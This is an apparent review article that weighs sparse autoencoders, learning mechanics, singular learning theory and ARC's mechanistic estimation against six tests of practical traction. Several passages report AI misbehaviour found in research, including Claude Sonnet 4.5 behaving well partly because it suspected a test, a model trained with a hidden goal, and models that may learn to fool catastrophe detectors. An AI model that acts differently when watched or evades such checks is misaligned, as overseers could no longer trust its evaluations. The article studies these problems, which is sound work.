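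In 2025, two groups compared sparse autoencoders with probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a network's internal activity. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, such as recognising from that activity whether a text has some property. They chose conditions that should have favoured sparse autoencoders, including few examples and wrong labels. Sparse autoencoders sometimes won on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar types of request, and classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did worse. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

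Both comparisons involved properties the researchers had already chosen. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should find, but a sparse autoencoder may reveal something nobody thought to label. AI companies have since used sparse autoencoders for this purpose. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers studied models that had begun to behave badly in general after training on bad advice in one narrow area. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled this behaviour.

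Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for features that had changed during training and found that several of those related to fake or suspicious situations had become stronger. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some tests. The model had therefore behaved well partly because it suspected a test, which Anthropic could not have learned from test scores alone.

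It is harder to say whether sparse autoencoders are the best way to make such discoveries. In another Anthropic experiment, four teams tried to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders helped some of them. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment did not isolate how much the sparse autoencoders helped. A fairer test would give every team the same data and budget, but give sparse autoencoders to only half of them.

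### Is a theory of training emerging?

Simon and colleagues argue that results like muP are early parts of a "learning mechanics", a theory of training modelled on the mechanics of physics. They point to simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, useful limits such as infinite width, simple laws that fit experiments, a growing understanding of training settings, and patterns that appear in many different networks. They admit that theory still "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Their theory would have to meet seven requirements:

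- fundamental: it starts from the basic description of how a network trains;
- mathematical: it makes exact statements about quantities;
- predictive: simple, repeatable measurements support its claims;
- comprehensive: it covers the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together;
- intuitive: it gives simple insights;
- useful: it helps engineers and provides a foundation for safety work;
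- humble: it is explicit about where it stops working.

The requirement to be predictive is weaker than the advance-prediction test, because a theory can meet it by explaining measurements researchers already had. In a review of the paper, Chan complained similarly that most of the field's results explain known facts and help mainly to produce more theory. He accepted muP as an exception, but said that people could have derived it from experiments or simple toy models. He also thought the programme less ambitious than interpretability, because it does not try to work out what any particular network has learned.

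A few days later, Chan partly withdrew this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. He had thought of muP as the work of one brilliant person, but on rereading he saw that it grew out of earlier research at Google Brain on how signals pass through networks with random weights. He now credits this line of research with cumulative progress and with predictions that have held up in practice. He did not change his mind about the classical bounds, and he still thinks it is far from established that there will be a theory of why large networks generalise or which features they learn.

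Some of this progress came from theorists who were willing to change their assumptions. An earlier theory of infinitely wide networks, the neural tangent kernel, led to elegant proofs about training. But it described networks whose internal features hardly change as they learn, and ordinary networks often outperform such networks. Other theorists took the infinite-width limit differently, so that features continue to change. Yang's work put both limits in one framework, and muP came from asking which scaling would let every layer learn as much as possible.

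Chan was right that simple mathematics is enough to derive muP. Jamie Simon, the lead author of the case for learning mechanics, co-wrote *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023), which derives the same scaling using only elementary linear algebra. But that paper came three years after the original, and a simpler proof found later does not make the first discovery useless. The formula from Shanghai is a more serious challenge to muP's traction, because it does the same job with hardly any theory.

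The six tests give different verdicts on the three lines of work:

| Test | Classical bounds | muP | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Passed, but the numbers are usually too large to be useful | Passed | Passed, but nobody can check the features against a true list |
| Advance prediction | Failed: bounds grew as error fell | Passed | Passed only in part: superposition appeared in toy models |
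| Baseline | Failed against a test on unseen data | Beat ordinary tuning, but lost to a fitted formula | Failed against probes for known concepts; unclear for discovery |
| Scale | Failed for the original networks | Passed up to about 10 billion weights | Passed on commercial models |
| Outside use | Little | Passed | Passed |
| Safety decision | Failed | Failed | Informed checks before a release, with no known effect on the decision |

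Simon and colleagues therefore have a good case that theory can help engineers, with muP as their best evidence, but a much weaker case that it can help with safety. A reader of Chan's retraction objected that muP seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, and Chan agreed that muP by itself is not relevant to safety. Learning mechanics also aims to predict average behaviour accurately rather than to provide guarantees about the worst case, which makes the theory easier to build and test but less useful for preventing rare catastrophes.

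## Does singular learning theory predict or change what networks learn?

Learning mechanics describes how training usually goes. Singular learning theory (SLT) addresses a question closer to safety, which is what solution a learner ends up with when several fit the training data. It gives a precise answer for Bayesian learning. Researchers have recently used tools based on SLT to change what networks learn, but there is much less evidence that they needed the theory to do so.

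### Counting the near-perfect settings

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which every setting of the weights produces different behaviour. Neural networks are singular, meaning many settings can produce the same behaviour. For example, if the next layer multiplies a unit's output by zero, the unit's own weights can take any value without affecting the network's output.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Take every setting whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best possible loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as

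volume ∝ ε^λ

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is w². The loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so the volume of settings within the tolerance shrinks as ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the volume shrinks as ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. When ε is 0.0001, the range of nearly perfect settings is 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴, because w⁴ is flatter near its minimum.

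*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)². The loss depends only on the sum, so an increase in u can cancel a decrease in v. The near-perfect settings form a strip, and λ is still 1/2. A regular model with d weights always has a λ of d/2. According to Levine, λ is smaller than d/2 whenever the best settings form a curve or surface instead of a single point.

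The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the same idea to the neighbourhood of one trained solution. A low LLC means the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss much, and in SLT such a solution counts as simple. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that, unlike ordinary measures of curvature, the LLC stays the same under a smooth change of the weights' coordinates.

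### When does the learner switch solutions?

The posterior is how a Bayesian learner divides its probability among the weight settings after seeing the data. A region of settings gets a large share if its best setting fits the data well, or if it contains a great many settings that fit nearly as well. Watanabe's free-energy formula combines these two effects. To leading order, after n examples, a region has free energy

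F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the region's best setting and the logarithm is natural. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ that is 5 higher. The penalty is 0.01n for the simple solution's worse fit and 5 log n for the complex solution's added complexity.

| Examples seen | Penalty for worse fit | Penalty for complexity | Favoured solution |
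|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | Complex |

The switch is quite sudden, with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at about 3,640 examples and 100 to 1 against it at about 4,690. The exact point is uncertain because the formula omits smaller terms, including the effect of the learner's starting assumptions. If those terms added 10 to the complex solution's free energy, the switch would come at about 5,290 examples.

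*You Are What You Eat* explains why this might matter for alignment. If the simple solution is misaligned and the complex one is what the developers intended, a learner may settle on the misaligned one even though the intended one fits the data better. In the example, collecting more data solves the problem. But if both solutions fit the data equally well, as they did for the agent in the coin game, the learner favours the one with the lower λ, and collecting more data of the same kind only strengthens that preference.

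Gradient descent may behave differently from the posterior. The posterior assigns probability to every region at once, whereas gradient descent starts from one point and takes small steps, so it may never come near the region with the most posterior probability. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe the link between them as a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem. It is also unclear what n should mean for gradient descent, which may use the same example many times.

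### How to measure the LLC

Nobody can map all the near-perfect settings of a large network, so researchers sample some of them:

1. Start from the trained weights and record the loss.
2. Take many small training steps, adding random noise to each one, while an extra term pulls the weights back towards the start like a spring.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited along the way, and subtract the starting loss.
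4. Multiply the result by nβ, where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss.

If nβ is 1,000 and the average loss rises from 2.00 to 2.03, the estimated LLC is 30. Noise raises the loss more for a tightly constrained solution, so the estimate is higher.

Edmund Lau and colleagues, who developed this method, tested it on networks with no nonlinear steps and up to 100 million weights. Theorists can calculate the exact answer for such networks, which made them a good first test. There is no exact answer to check against for ordinary language models, and the spring is hard to set. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried the standard settings on Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. The sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no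 longer sampling near the trained solution. When they made the spring strong enough to prevent this, it determined almost all of the result.

They then restricted the samples to settings that preserved the model's predictions. In theory, the estimate should level off at the LLC as the sampler becomes more sensitive to small rises in loss. In Pythia-1B it kept growing, and a hundredfold increase in sensitivity made the estimate for a typical part of the network about 16 times as large. The method can still rank solutions under fixed settings, but it doesn't give a single count of a large model's constrained directions.

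### Does the LLC track what a network learns?

The earliest evidence came from watching small models train. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, working with Timaeus, tracked the LLC in a two-layer language model with three million weights. They divided training into stages according to when the LLC rose, fell or levelled off. These stages coincided with changes in what the model could do. It first predicted common pairs of words, then longer phrases, and then learned to continue phrases that had appeared earlier in the text. They called this suggestive evidence, which seems right. Many measurements change when a model learns something new, so the match in timing does not show that the LLC explains why the model learns it.

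Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, made a more specific prediction about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They predicted that regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable one, would fall in sudden steps and that the LLC would rise at each step. They extended the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of the loss. Their main theorem covers environments without randomness and some others.

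They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise in a random place. The mouse usually went through three phases. First it moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average LLC was 28 in the random phase, 126 in the corner phase and 329 in the final phase.

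If training had stopped in the corner phase, the mouse would have had the wrong goal, so this is a small model of an alignment failure. The LLC rose as predicted, but most measures of complexity would probably rise as a mouse progressed from "go up or left" to "find the cheese". The formula could also predict when the switches should happen, which would be a much harder test. But that requires knowing how gradient descent relates to the posterior, which Elliott and colleagues list as an open problem.

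Einar Urdshals and colleagues also applied the method to much larger models, Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and found that models with a higher estimated LLC were harder to compress. This fits the idea that the LLC measures complexity, but it does not connect the LLC to anything in particular that a model has learned.

Ji and colleagues looked for that connection. They chose a task with a known solution, closing nested brackets in the right order, and switched off parts of Pythia-1B to find out which ones the model relied on. They identified 26 of the 144 components as important. They compared these results with the geometry of the loss only afterwards, using 154 snapshots from training.

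In the final model, components with higher estimated LLCs tended to matter more when switched off, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation dropped to 0.16 for brackets in natural text. During training, changes in the curvature around a component correlated with changes in its importance at 0.51, but most of this was a trend across the whole model. Comparing each component's curvature with the importance of a typical component, instead of its own, still gave a correlation of 0.50.

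A simpler measurement did much better. Ji and colleagues turned each component's output up or down slightly and recorded how much the predictions changed. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.97 with the component's importance, and the curvature added almost no further information. This is not surprising, since switching off a component means turning its output down to zero, but the measurement is still a demanding baseline for the LLC.

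The test also shows that little of the estimate is specific to SLT. Where the model's predictions stayed the same, curvature, the w² part of the loss, accounted for nearly all of the estimate. At one representative setting, the correction for w⁴ effects was 0.03%. Statisticians could already calculate the curvature part, which is exactly half of the "effective number of well-determined parameters" that David MacKay defined in 1992. When the sampler moved farther, it detected more, including signs that the model was learning how far back the matching bracket was, but it was no longer measuring the local quantity that the theory defines.

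### Which training examples produce which behaviour?

A developer usually wants to know how to change a network, not just how complex it is. SLT researchers approach this through susceptibilities, which estimate how a property of the network would respond if one training example counted for slightly more. The method again samples many slightly altered copies of the network. If the copies that do well on a particular example also tend to score high on the property, giving that example more weight should increase the property. In symbols, the susceptibility of a property φ to an example x is

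χ = −Cov(φ, loss on x − average loss)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together across the copies.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to group pieces of text that affect a language model with 14 million weights in similar ways, and found 510 groups. When the researchers sampled with random noise that ignored the loss, they found 288. The loss around the trained weights therefore contains information that random noise does not. Wang and Murfet report that half of the 510 groups match features that a sparse autoencoder found in a related model, so the two methods partly agree.

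Patterning, which Wang and Murfet introduced in January 2026, runs this calculation backwards. The researcher chooses a change in the network and works out the smallest change to the data that should produce it. Suppose three examples have susceptibilities of 2, −1 and −1 for some property, and the researcher wants to raise that property by 1. The smallest change adds 0.33 to the weight of the first example and subtracts 0.17 from each of the others, which gives 2 × 0.33 + 0.17 + 0.17 = 1. This assumes that the network responds in proportion to the change in the data, which is reliable only for small changes.

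Wang and Murfet first tried the method on the three-million-parameter language model. Such models often develop an induction circuit, a group of components that continues a repeated phrase. For example, if "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts "cat" the next time "the" appears. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the words that most strongly encouraged this circuit, then trained new models with those words counting for more or less in training. The circuit hardly formed when the words were given no weight, and it formed sooner when their weight was doubled or quadrupled. However, anyone who knew what the circuit did could have guessed that removing repeated phrases would prevent it from forming. In two side experiments, they changed the data by hand, without calculating the best change, and the model's internal organisation changed as they expected.

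Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets is more impressive. They trained small networks to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested, but left out all sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network could then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets of each kind. Only its answers on the missing sequences would show which rule it had learned. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in networks that had learned each rule, and used the measurements to design two sets of extra examples. Both rules gave the same answer on every extra example, so the new labels favoured neither rule.

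They trained 100 networks on each version of the data. With the original data, networks correctly rejected the missing sequences 31% of the time on average. The extra examples designed to favour counting reduced this to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count. The examples designed to favour nesting raised it to 50%. Both changes were in the predicted direction.

The theory correctly predicted the mechanism in only one of the two cases. The examples meant to favour counting raised the LLC of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution nearly unchanged, as predicted. The examples meant to favour nesting should have raised the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for the method's assumption of a proportional response. A correct result reached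 through a different mechanism than predicted is weaker support for the theory, but it still shows that the method can find useful examples.

### A test on a reward model

In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet) applied patterning to reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Many reward models give higher scores to answers that are longer or have more formatting, even when those answers are wrong. The researchers, by then at Resolution, trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on 74,508 pairs of answers. They then used patterning to calculate a new weight for each pair, swapped which answer counted as better in the roughly 5% of pairs where that weight was negative, and trained the model again.

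They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. The longer or more formatted answer is the better one in easy pairs and the worse one in hard pairs.

| Test | Before patterning | After patterning |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, matched style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
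| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

Patterning made the model much less biased but no more accurate overall. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target for the change and to measure the result, so it was not an independent test, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings. The gain on hard pairs was 36 percentage points for general chat but almost nothing for computer code.

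Patterning's closest competitor was SteerRM, which needs no retraining and suppresses formatting features that it finds with a sparse autoencoder. SteerRM's best published gain on hard pairs was 13.2 points, compared with 14.2 for patterning, but the comparison is rough because the SteerRM results come from other reward models. Patterning clearly beat a simple scheme that set the weights by length alone, which overcorrected and reduced performance on RewardBench 2 far more.

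The correction against length reduced accuracy from 96% to 52% on easy RM-Bench pairs whose questions sound dangerous but deserve a proper answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal, since correcting against length would make refusals look better. They found a small class of such pairs, confirmed by experiment that it caused most of the drop, and used this to design a gentler correction. That version gained 10.2 points on hard pairs and 1.7 overall, but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2.

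The same weights also reduced the bias in models of two billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly reduced it in a model from another company. This suggests that the weights capture something about the data. A developer could also reduce the computation needed by calculating the weights on a small model and using them on a large one, as with muP.

### Would plain experiments work as well?

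Sceptics can explain most of these successes without SLT. An engineer who wants a network to check nesting can add a few sequences such as "))((" to the training data and label them as incorrect. To make a reward model less biased, the engineer can collect better data. Wang and colleagues cite a team that selected 26 million pairs of answers and trained reward models with state-of-the-art resistance to the same biases. An engineer can also train a small model on each of several datasets and keep the dataset that works.

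Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). SLT implies that Bayesian learners favour solutions that many weight settings produce. It does not show that these solutions suit real problems, which it would need to show to explain why networks generalise. The same theorems would apply to a singular model designed to favour useless solutions. Supporters can reply that they measure the LLC in real networks instead of deriving everything from theorems, but that replaces a general explanation with a series of experiments.

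The best argument for the theory is that experiments cover only the cases someone thinks to try. An engineer can add "))((" to the data only after noticing that such sequences are missing. *You Are What You Eat* also argues that people should not expect a shallow, empirical understanding to keep them safe from a powerful technology. Like the steam-boiler comparison, this argument depends on AI being harder to test than earlier technologies.

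Measuring the effect of each pair in the reward model's data by leaving it out would take 74,508 training runs, whereas susceptibilities estimate all the effects from one set of samples. However, influence functions, an older family of methods, also estimate the effect of individual examples without retraining. Wang and Murfet argue that patterning differs because it targets a network's internal structure, while influence functions usually target its predictions. That difference is very small in the reward-model experiment, where the targets were losses on a benchmark. The experiment therefore supports sampling around trained weights as a way to choose data, but it barely tests whether the LLC determines which solution a network learns.

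The bracket experiment is the best evidence so far for a conclusion that goes beyond the examples tested, because the added data gave no direct hint about the missing sequences. But the researchers already had networks that had learned each rule, and could tell them apart with the missing sequences. A developer worried about an unknown hidden goal would have neither those networks nor a test to tell them apart. A good next step would be a contest between three teams with equal computing budgets, one using patterning, one using influence functions and one using ordinary experiments. Each would try to steer a network's behaviour on cases that only the judges had seen.

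### From Timaeus's questions to the six tests

The two doubts Timaeus started with, about scale and about realistic models, are only partly resolved. Researchers can now run the calculations on models with billions of weights, but the results from Pythia-1B leave it unclear how to interpret the numbers. The predictions about stages of learning have held up in small transformers and in the cheese game. In a realistic language model, the link between geometry and function was weak once the researchers accounted for trends across the whole model.

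The reward-model experiment came closest to Timaeus's 2025 goal of techniques for making frontier models safer, but it was done in 2026 on an open model well behind the frontier. Still, the research progressed quickly, moving from synthetic brackets to a known fault in a nine-billion-parameter model within a year.

| Test | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Partly passed | The LLC is accurate where the exact answer is known, but depends heavily on sampling settings in a large language model |
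| Advance prediction | Partly passed | Patterning shifted the bracket networks in the predicted direction, though one of the two predicted mechanisms was wrong |
| Baseline | Not passed | Patterning roughly matched SteerRM, and a simpler measurement beat curvature at tracking which components matter |
| Scale | Partly passed | Patterning worked on models of up to 27 billion weights, but the evidence that the LLC predicts learning comes from small ones |
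| Outside use | Not passed | Outsiders study the theory, but none is known to rely on it for a practical job |
| Safety decision | Not passed | No developer is known to have changed the training or release of a risky model because of it |

The verdict on outside use could change soonest. The researchers in Los Angeles tested the theory without belonging to the programme, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the study of how models develop during training as one of six main approaches to interpretability. Both suggest outside interest, but they don't show that anyone outside the programme relies on the theory. SLT merits further work, especially on patterning, but it doesn't yet have traction because nobody has shown that it does any job better than a simpler method using the same resources.

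## Can a network's behaviour be estimated without running it?

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has focused on making mechanistic estimates, which predict a network's average output from its weights, at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Its researchers can now do this for wide networks with random weights, but not for trained ones.

### From heuristic arguments to a measurable goal

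In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there is a general way to estimate a quantity by deduction when nobody can prove its exact value. Mathematicians often do this with heuristic arguments. Near one million, for example, about one number in 14 is prime. If whether N is prime were independent of whether N + 2 is prime, about one number in 190 would begin a pair of primes two apart. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for primes one apart, which is badly wrong. One number in each such pair is even, and taking that into account lowers the estimate to zero.

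ARC's central belief is that such structure always exists when a heuristic estimate is far off. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that people have eventually explained essentially every such surprise in mathematics and physics, and that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the idea the "no coincidence principle". Neural networks are an obvious exception to this record of explanation. Christiano can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but cannot deduce that rate from how the model works.

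For several years ARC had no standard for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. In November 2025, it announced that it had adopted the standard of matching or beating random sampling. It also described how a developer might use such estimates. The developer builds a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One algorithm then searches for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe, while another trains the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. Both algorithms need an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which sampling cannot provide when catastrophes are extremely rare. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸.

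A model smarter than the detector might also learn to fool it. ARC treats that as a separate problem, so even a perfect estimator would not be enough to make this scheme work.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that every kind of network has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute, provided the estimator is given a short explanation of the particular network's structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

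In symbols, let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ. The estimator G has to find the average output over random inputs x, and c is a context that determines which average it has to find. G also receives an explanation π and a tolerance ε. The principle holds that for every architecture M there is a G, and for every θ there is a π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

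1. G takes at most a constant times 1/ε² as long as running the network once.
2. G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² random inputs. If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator may use roughly the computing time of 10,000 runs, and its squared error can be at most a ten-thousandth of the output's variance. The context keeps the explanation from simply containing the answer, because a short explanation cannot hold the answers for a huge number of contexts.

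The principle is only that a good explanation exists, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation in time proportional to the training time. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Matching sampling would not be enough to detect very rare catastrophes. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that if an event is rare enough, guessing that its probability is zero is extremely accurate in absolute terms. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸, the guess has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, which satisfies the second condition for any budget up to about 10¹⁸ runs. ARC's case for safety depends on its further expectation that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would easily beat sampling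 on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones.

### Why "mechanistic" is still informal

The third condition has no formal definition. ARC's working rule is that an estimator should never assume a network behaves on unchecked inputs as it does on checked ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, about a million in all, and a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. Someone then checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would give only 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would keep the original estimate of 0 for every unchecked input. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator may give an estimate of 1 only when it has that explanation.

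Estimating behaviour without test runs seems perverse for an ordinary network, but less so for one that may have learned to behave well whenever it is tested. ARC also rules out relying on samples for any part of the network, or for anything an analyst builds from it. For example, a mechanistic estimate cannot be based on the assumption that two units always rise and fall together just because they did on 100 samples.

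A mechanistic estimator may choose at random which inputs to check, so banning randomness would not capture the idea. ARC's researchers say their opinions about what counts as mechanistic are firm enough to guide their work. But an outsider who found an estimator that met the first two conditions would still have to ask them whether it met the third.

### Cumulant propagation through one layer

ARC's main method, cumulant propagation, dates from the 2022 paper. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method calculates how each layer changes these numbers, without passing any input through the network.

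A layer with two units can show the steps. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a standard bell curve. The units compute z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. A function called ReLU then replaces negative results with zero.

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. Both averages are 0, both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.
2. Apply the weights. The averages of z₁ and z₂ are still 0 and their variances are still 1, but their covariance is 0.6, because both depend on x₁.
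3. Calculate what ReLU does to each unit separately. For a bell curve there is an exact formula, which gives an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34.
4. Approximate the new covariance. The simplest formula multiplies the old one by a factor for each unit, here 0.5 and 0.5, which gives 0.15. The true value is 0.18.
5. Use these numbers as the starting point for the next layer.

Now suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts half of the second result from the first and applies ReLU again. Before ReLU, the unit's value has an average of 0.20 and an estimated variance of 0.28. Assuming this value follows a bell curve gives an average of 0.32 after ReLU, but the true average is 0.26. The estimate is off because the covariance was slightly wrong and because a combination of only two such numbers does not follow a bell curve.

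Both errors shrink in wide networks. A sum of hundreds of weakly related numbers roughly follows a bell curve. At width 256, the correlation between two units is typically around 1/16, and the covariance formula is then off by about 2%. The analyst can track higher-order cumulants for more accuracy, but their number grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 units has about 65,000 second-order cumulants and 17 million third-order ones.

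### The result for wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain chains of layers like the one above. They found a compact way to store the higher-order cumulants that makes the calculation faster by a factor of about n, the network's width, without changing the answer. They then proved that, for a squared error of about ε²,

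time for sampling ∝ n²/ε², time for cumulant propagation ∝ n/ε²

At width 256, the method would therefore be 256 times faster if the constants were equal. The theorem applies to networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, when the allowed error is small enough that sampling would need at least about n² inputs. It also assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof.

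Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks 256 units wide, using 17 billion random inputs to establish the right answers. With four hidden layers, it beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. They also tried a stronger baseline, quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs out evenly instead of choosing them at random, but it was only one to ten times better than ordinary sampling.

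The theory helped design the algorithm. It implied that the error should fall as 1/nᴷ, where K is the highest order of cumulant tracked, but only if the algorithm included two corrections that a simpler version lacked. One is to calculate variances separately from covariances, as in step 3 above. In the experiments, the error fell at about the predicted rate in wide networks, and it stopped falling when the researchers removed the corrections.

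The rare-event test bears most directly on safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. They gave their method about as much computing as 5,695 random samples take. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than a guess of zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower than that, the method's typical error in these networks was under 30% of the true probability, whereas a guess of zero is always off by 100%. The method beat all the baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,700.

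However, the algorithms are often slower than sampling in wall-clock time. The researchers counted arithmetic operations and did not seriously try to make the code fast. They expect better engineering to fix the slowness.

Depth is a harder problem. The researchers conjecture that the method's error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, so doubling the depth of a wide network would make the error about eight times larger when K is 3. Sampling error does not grow with depth. In networks with eight hidden layers of width 256, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Frontier models are much wider than that, which should help, but they are also deeper and have a different design.

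### What would trained networks require?

The method works on random networks because the departures from a bell curve that it ignores are small, but training can make some of them large. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator after each training step, using "advice" about which departures now matter. One idea is to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, though ARC does not think this works exactly as stated.

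AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, shows why good advice is hard to define. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely specifies the trained network, but using it would mean repeating the whole training. ARC suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but quicker to run. Michael Winer, who wrote this overview, admits that many of these ideas are half-baked, because ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of structure. He writes that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag".

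ARC has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained final layer. Cumulant propagation doesn't suit these networks because the most important cumulants may be of high order. ARC instead expresses each cumulant as an infinite sum of terms built from tables of numbers, which the advice can supply. By November 2025 it could compute the sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for other cases.

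A practical tool would also have to handle real inputs, such as the requests people send to a chatbot. No one can deduce how often users ask for homework help, so the estimator has to learn this from data. ARC accepts sampling for this purpose because nobody has shaped the world's data to fool testers, whereas training may have shaped a model to do so. Winer says this problem has recently become a set of well-defined technical questions, but that ARC has spent very little time on them.

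Even small trained networks are hard to estimate without running them. Before ARC adopted its current goal, it tested ways of estimating rare outputs in language models with one to four layers. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reported that methods using the models' internals beat ordinary sampling. Another form of sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the bias, did better still. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) described high-performing methods for trained networks as a challenge "even for tiny models". By early December 2026, ARC had not announced a method that beats sampling on a fully trained network.

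### A contest and a counterexample

The challenge is a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Entrants write a program that receives a network's weights and estimates its average outputs within a fixed limit on arithmetic. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, ranks entries on networks the entrants have not seen. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but Hilton and colleagues said in advance that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

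The organisers made this risky prediction riskier. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), they increased the networks' depth from eight layers to 32 while keeping the width at 256, a setting in which ARC's own method is weakest. They also raised the prize fund to more than $150,000.

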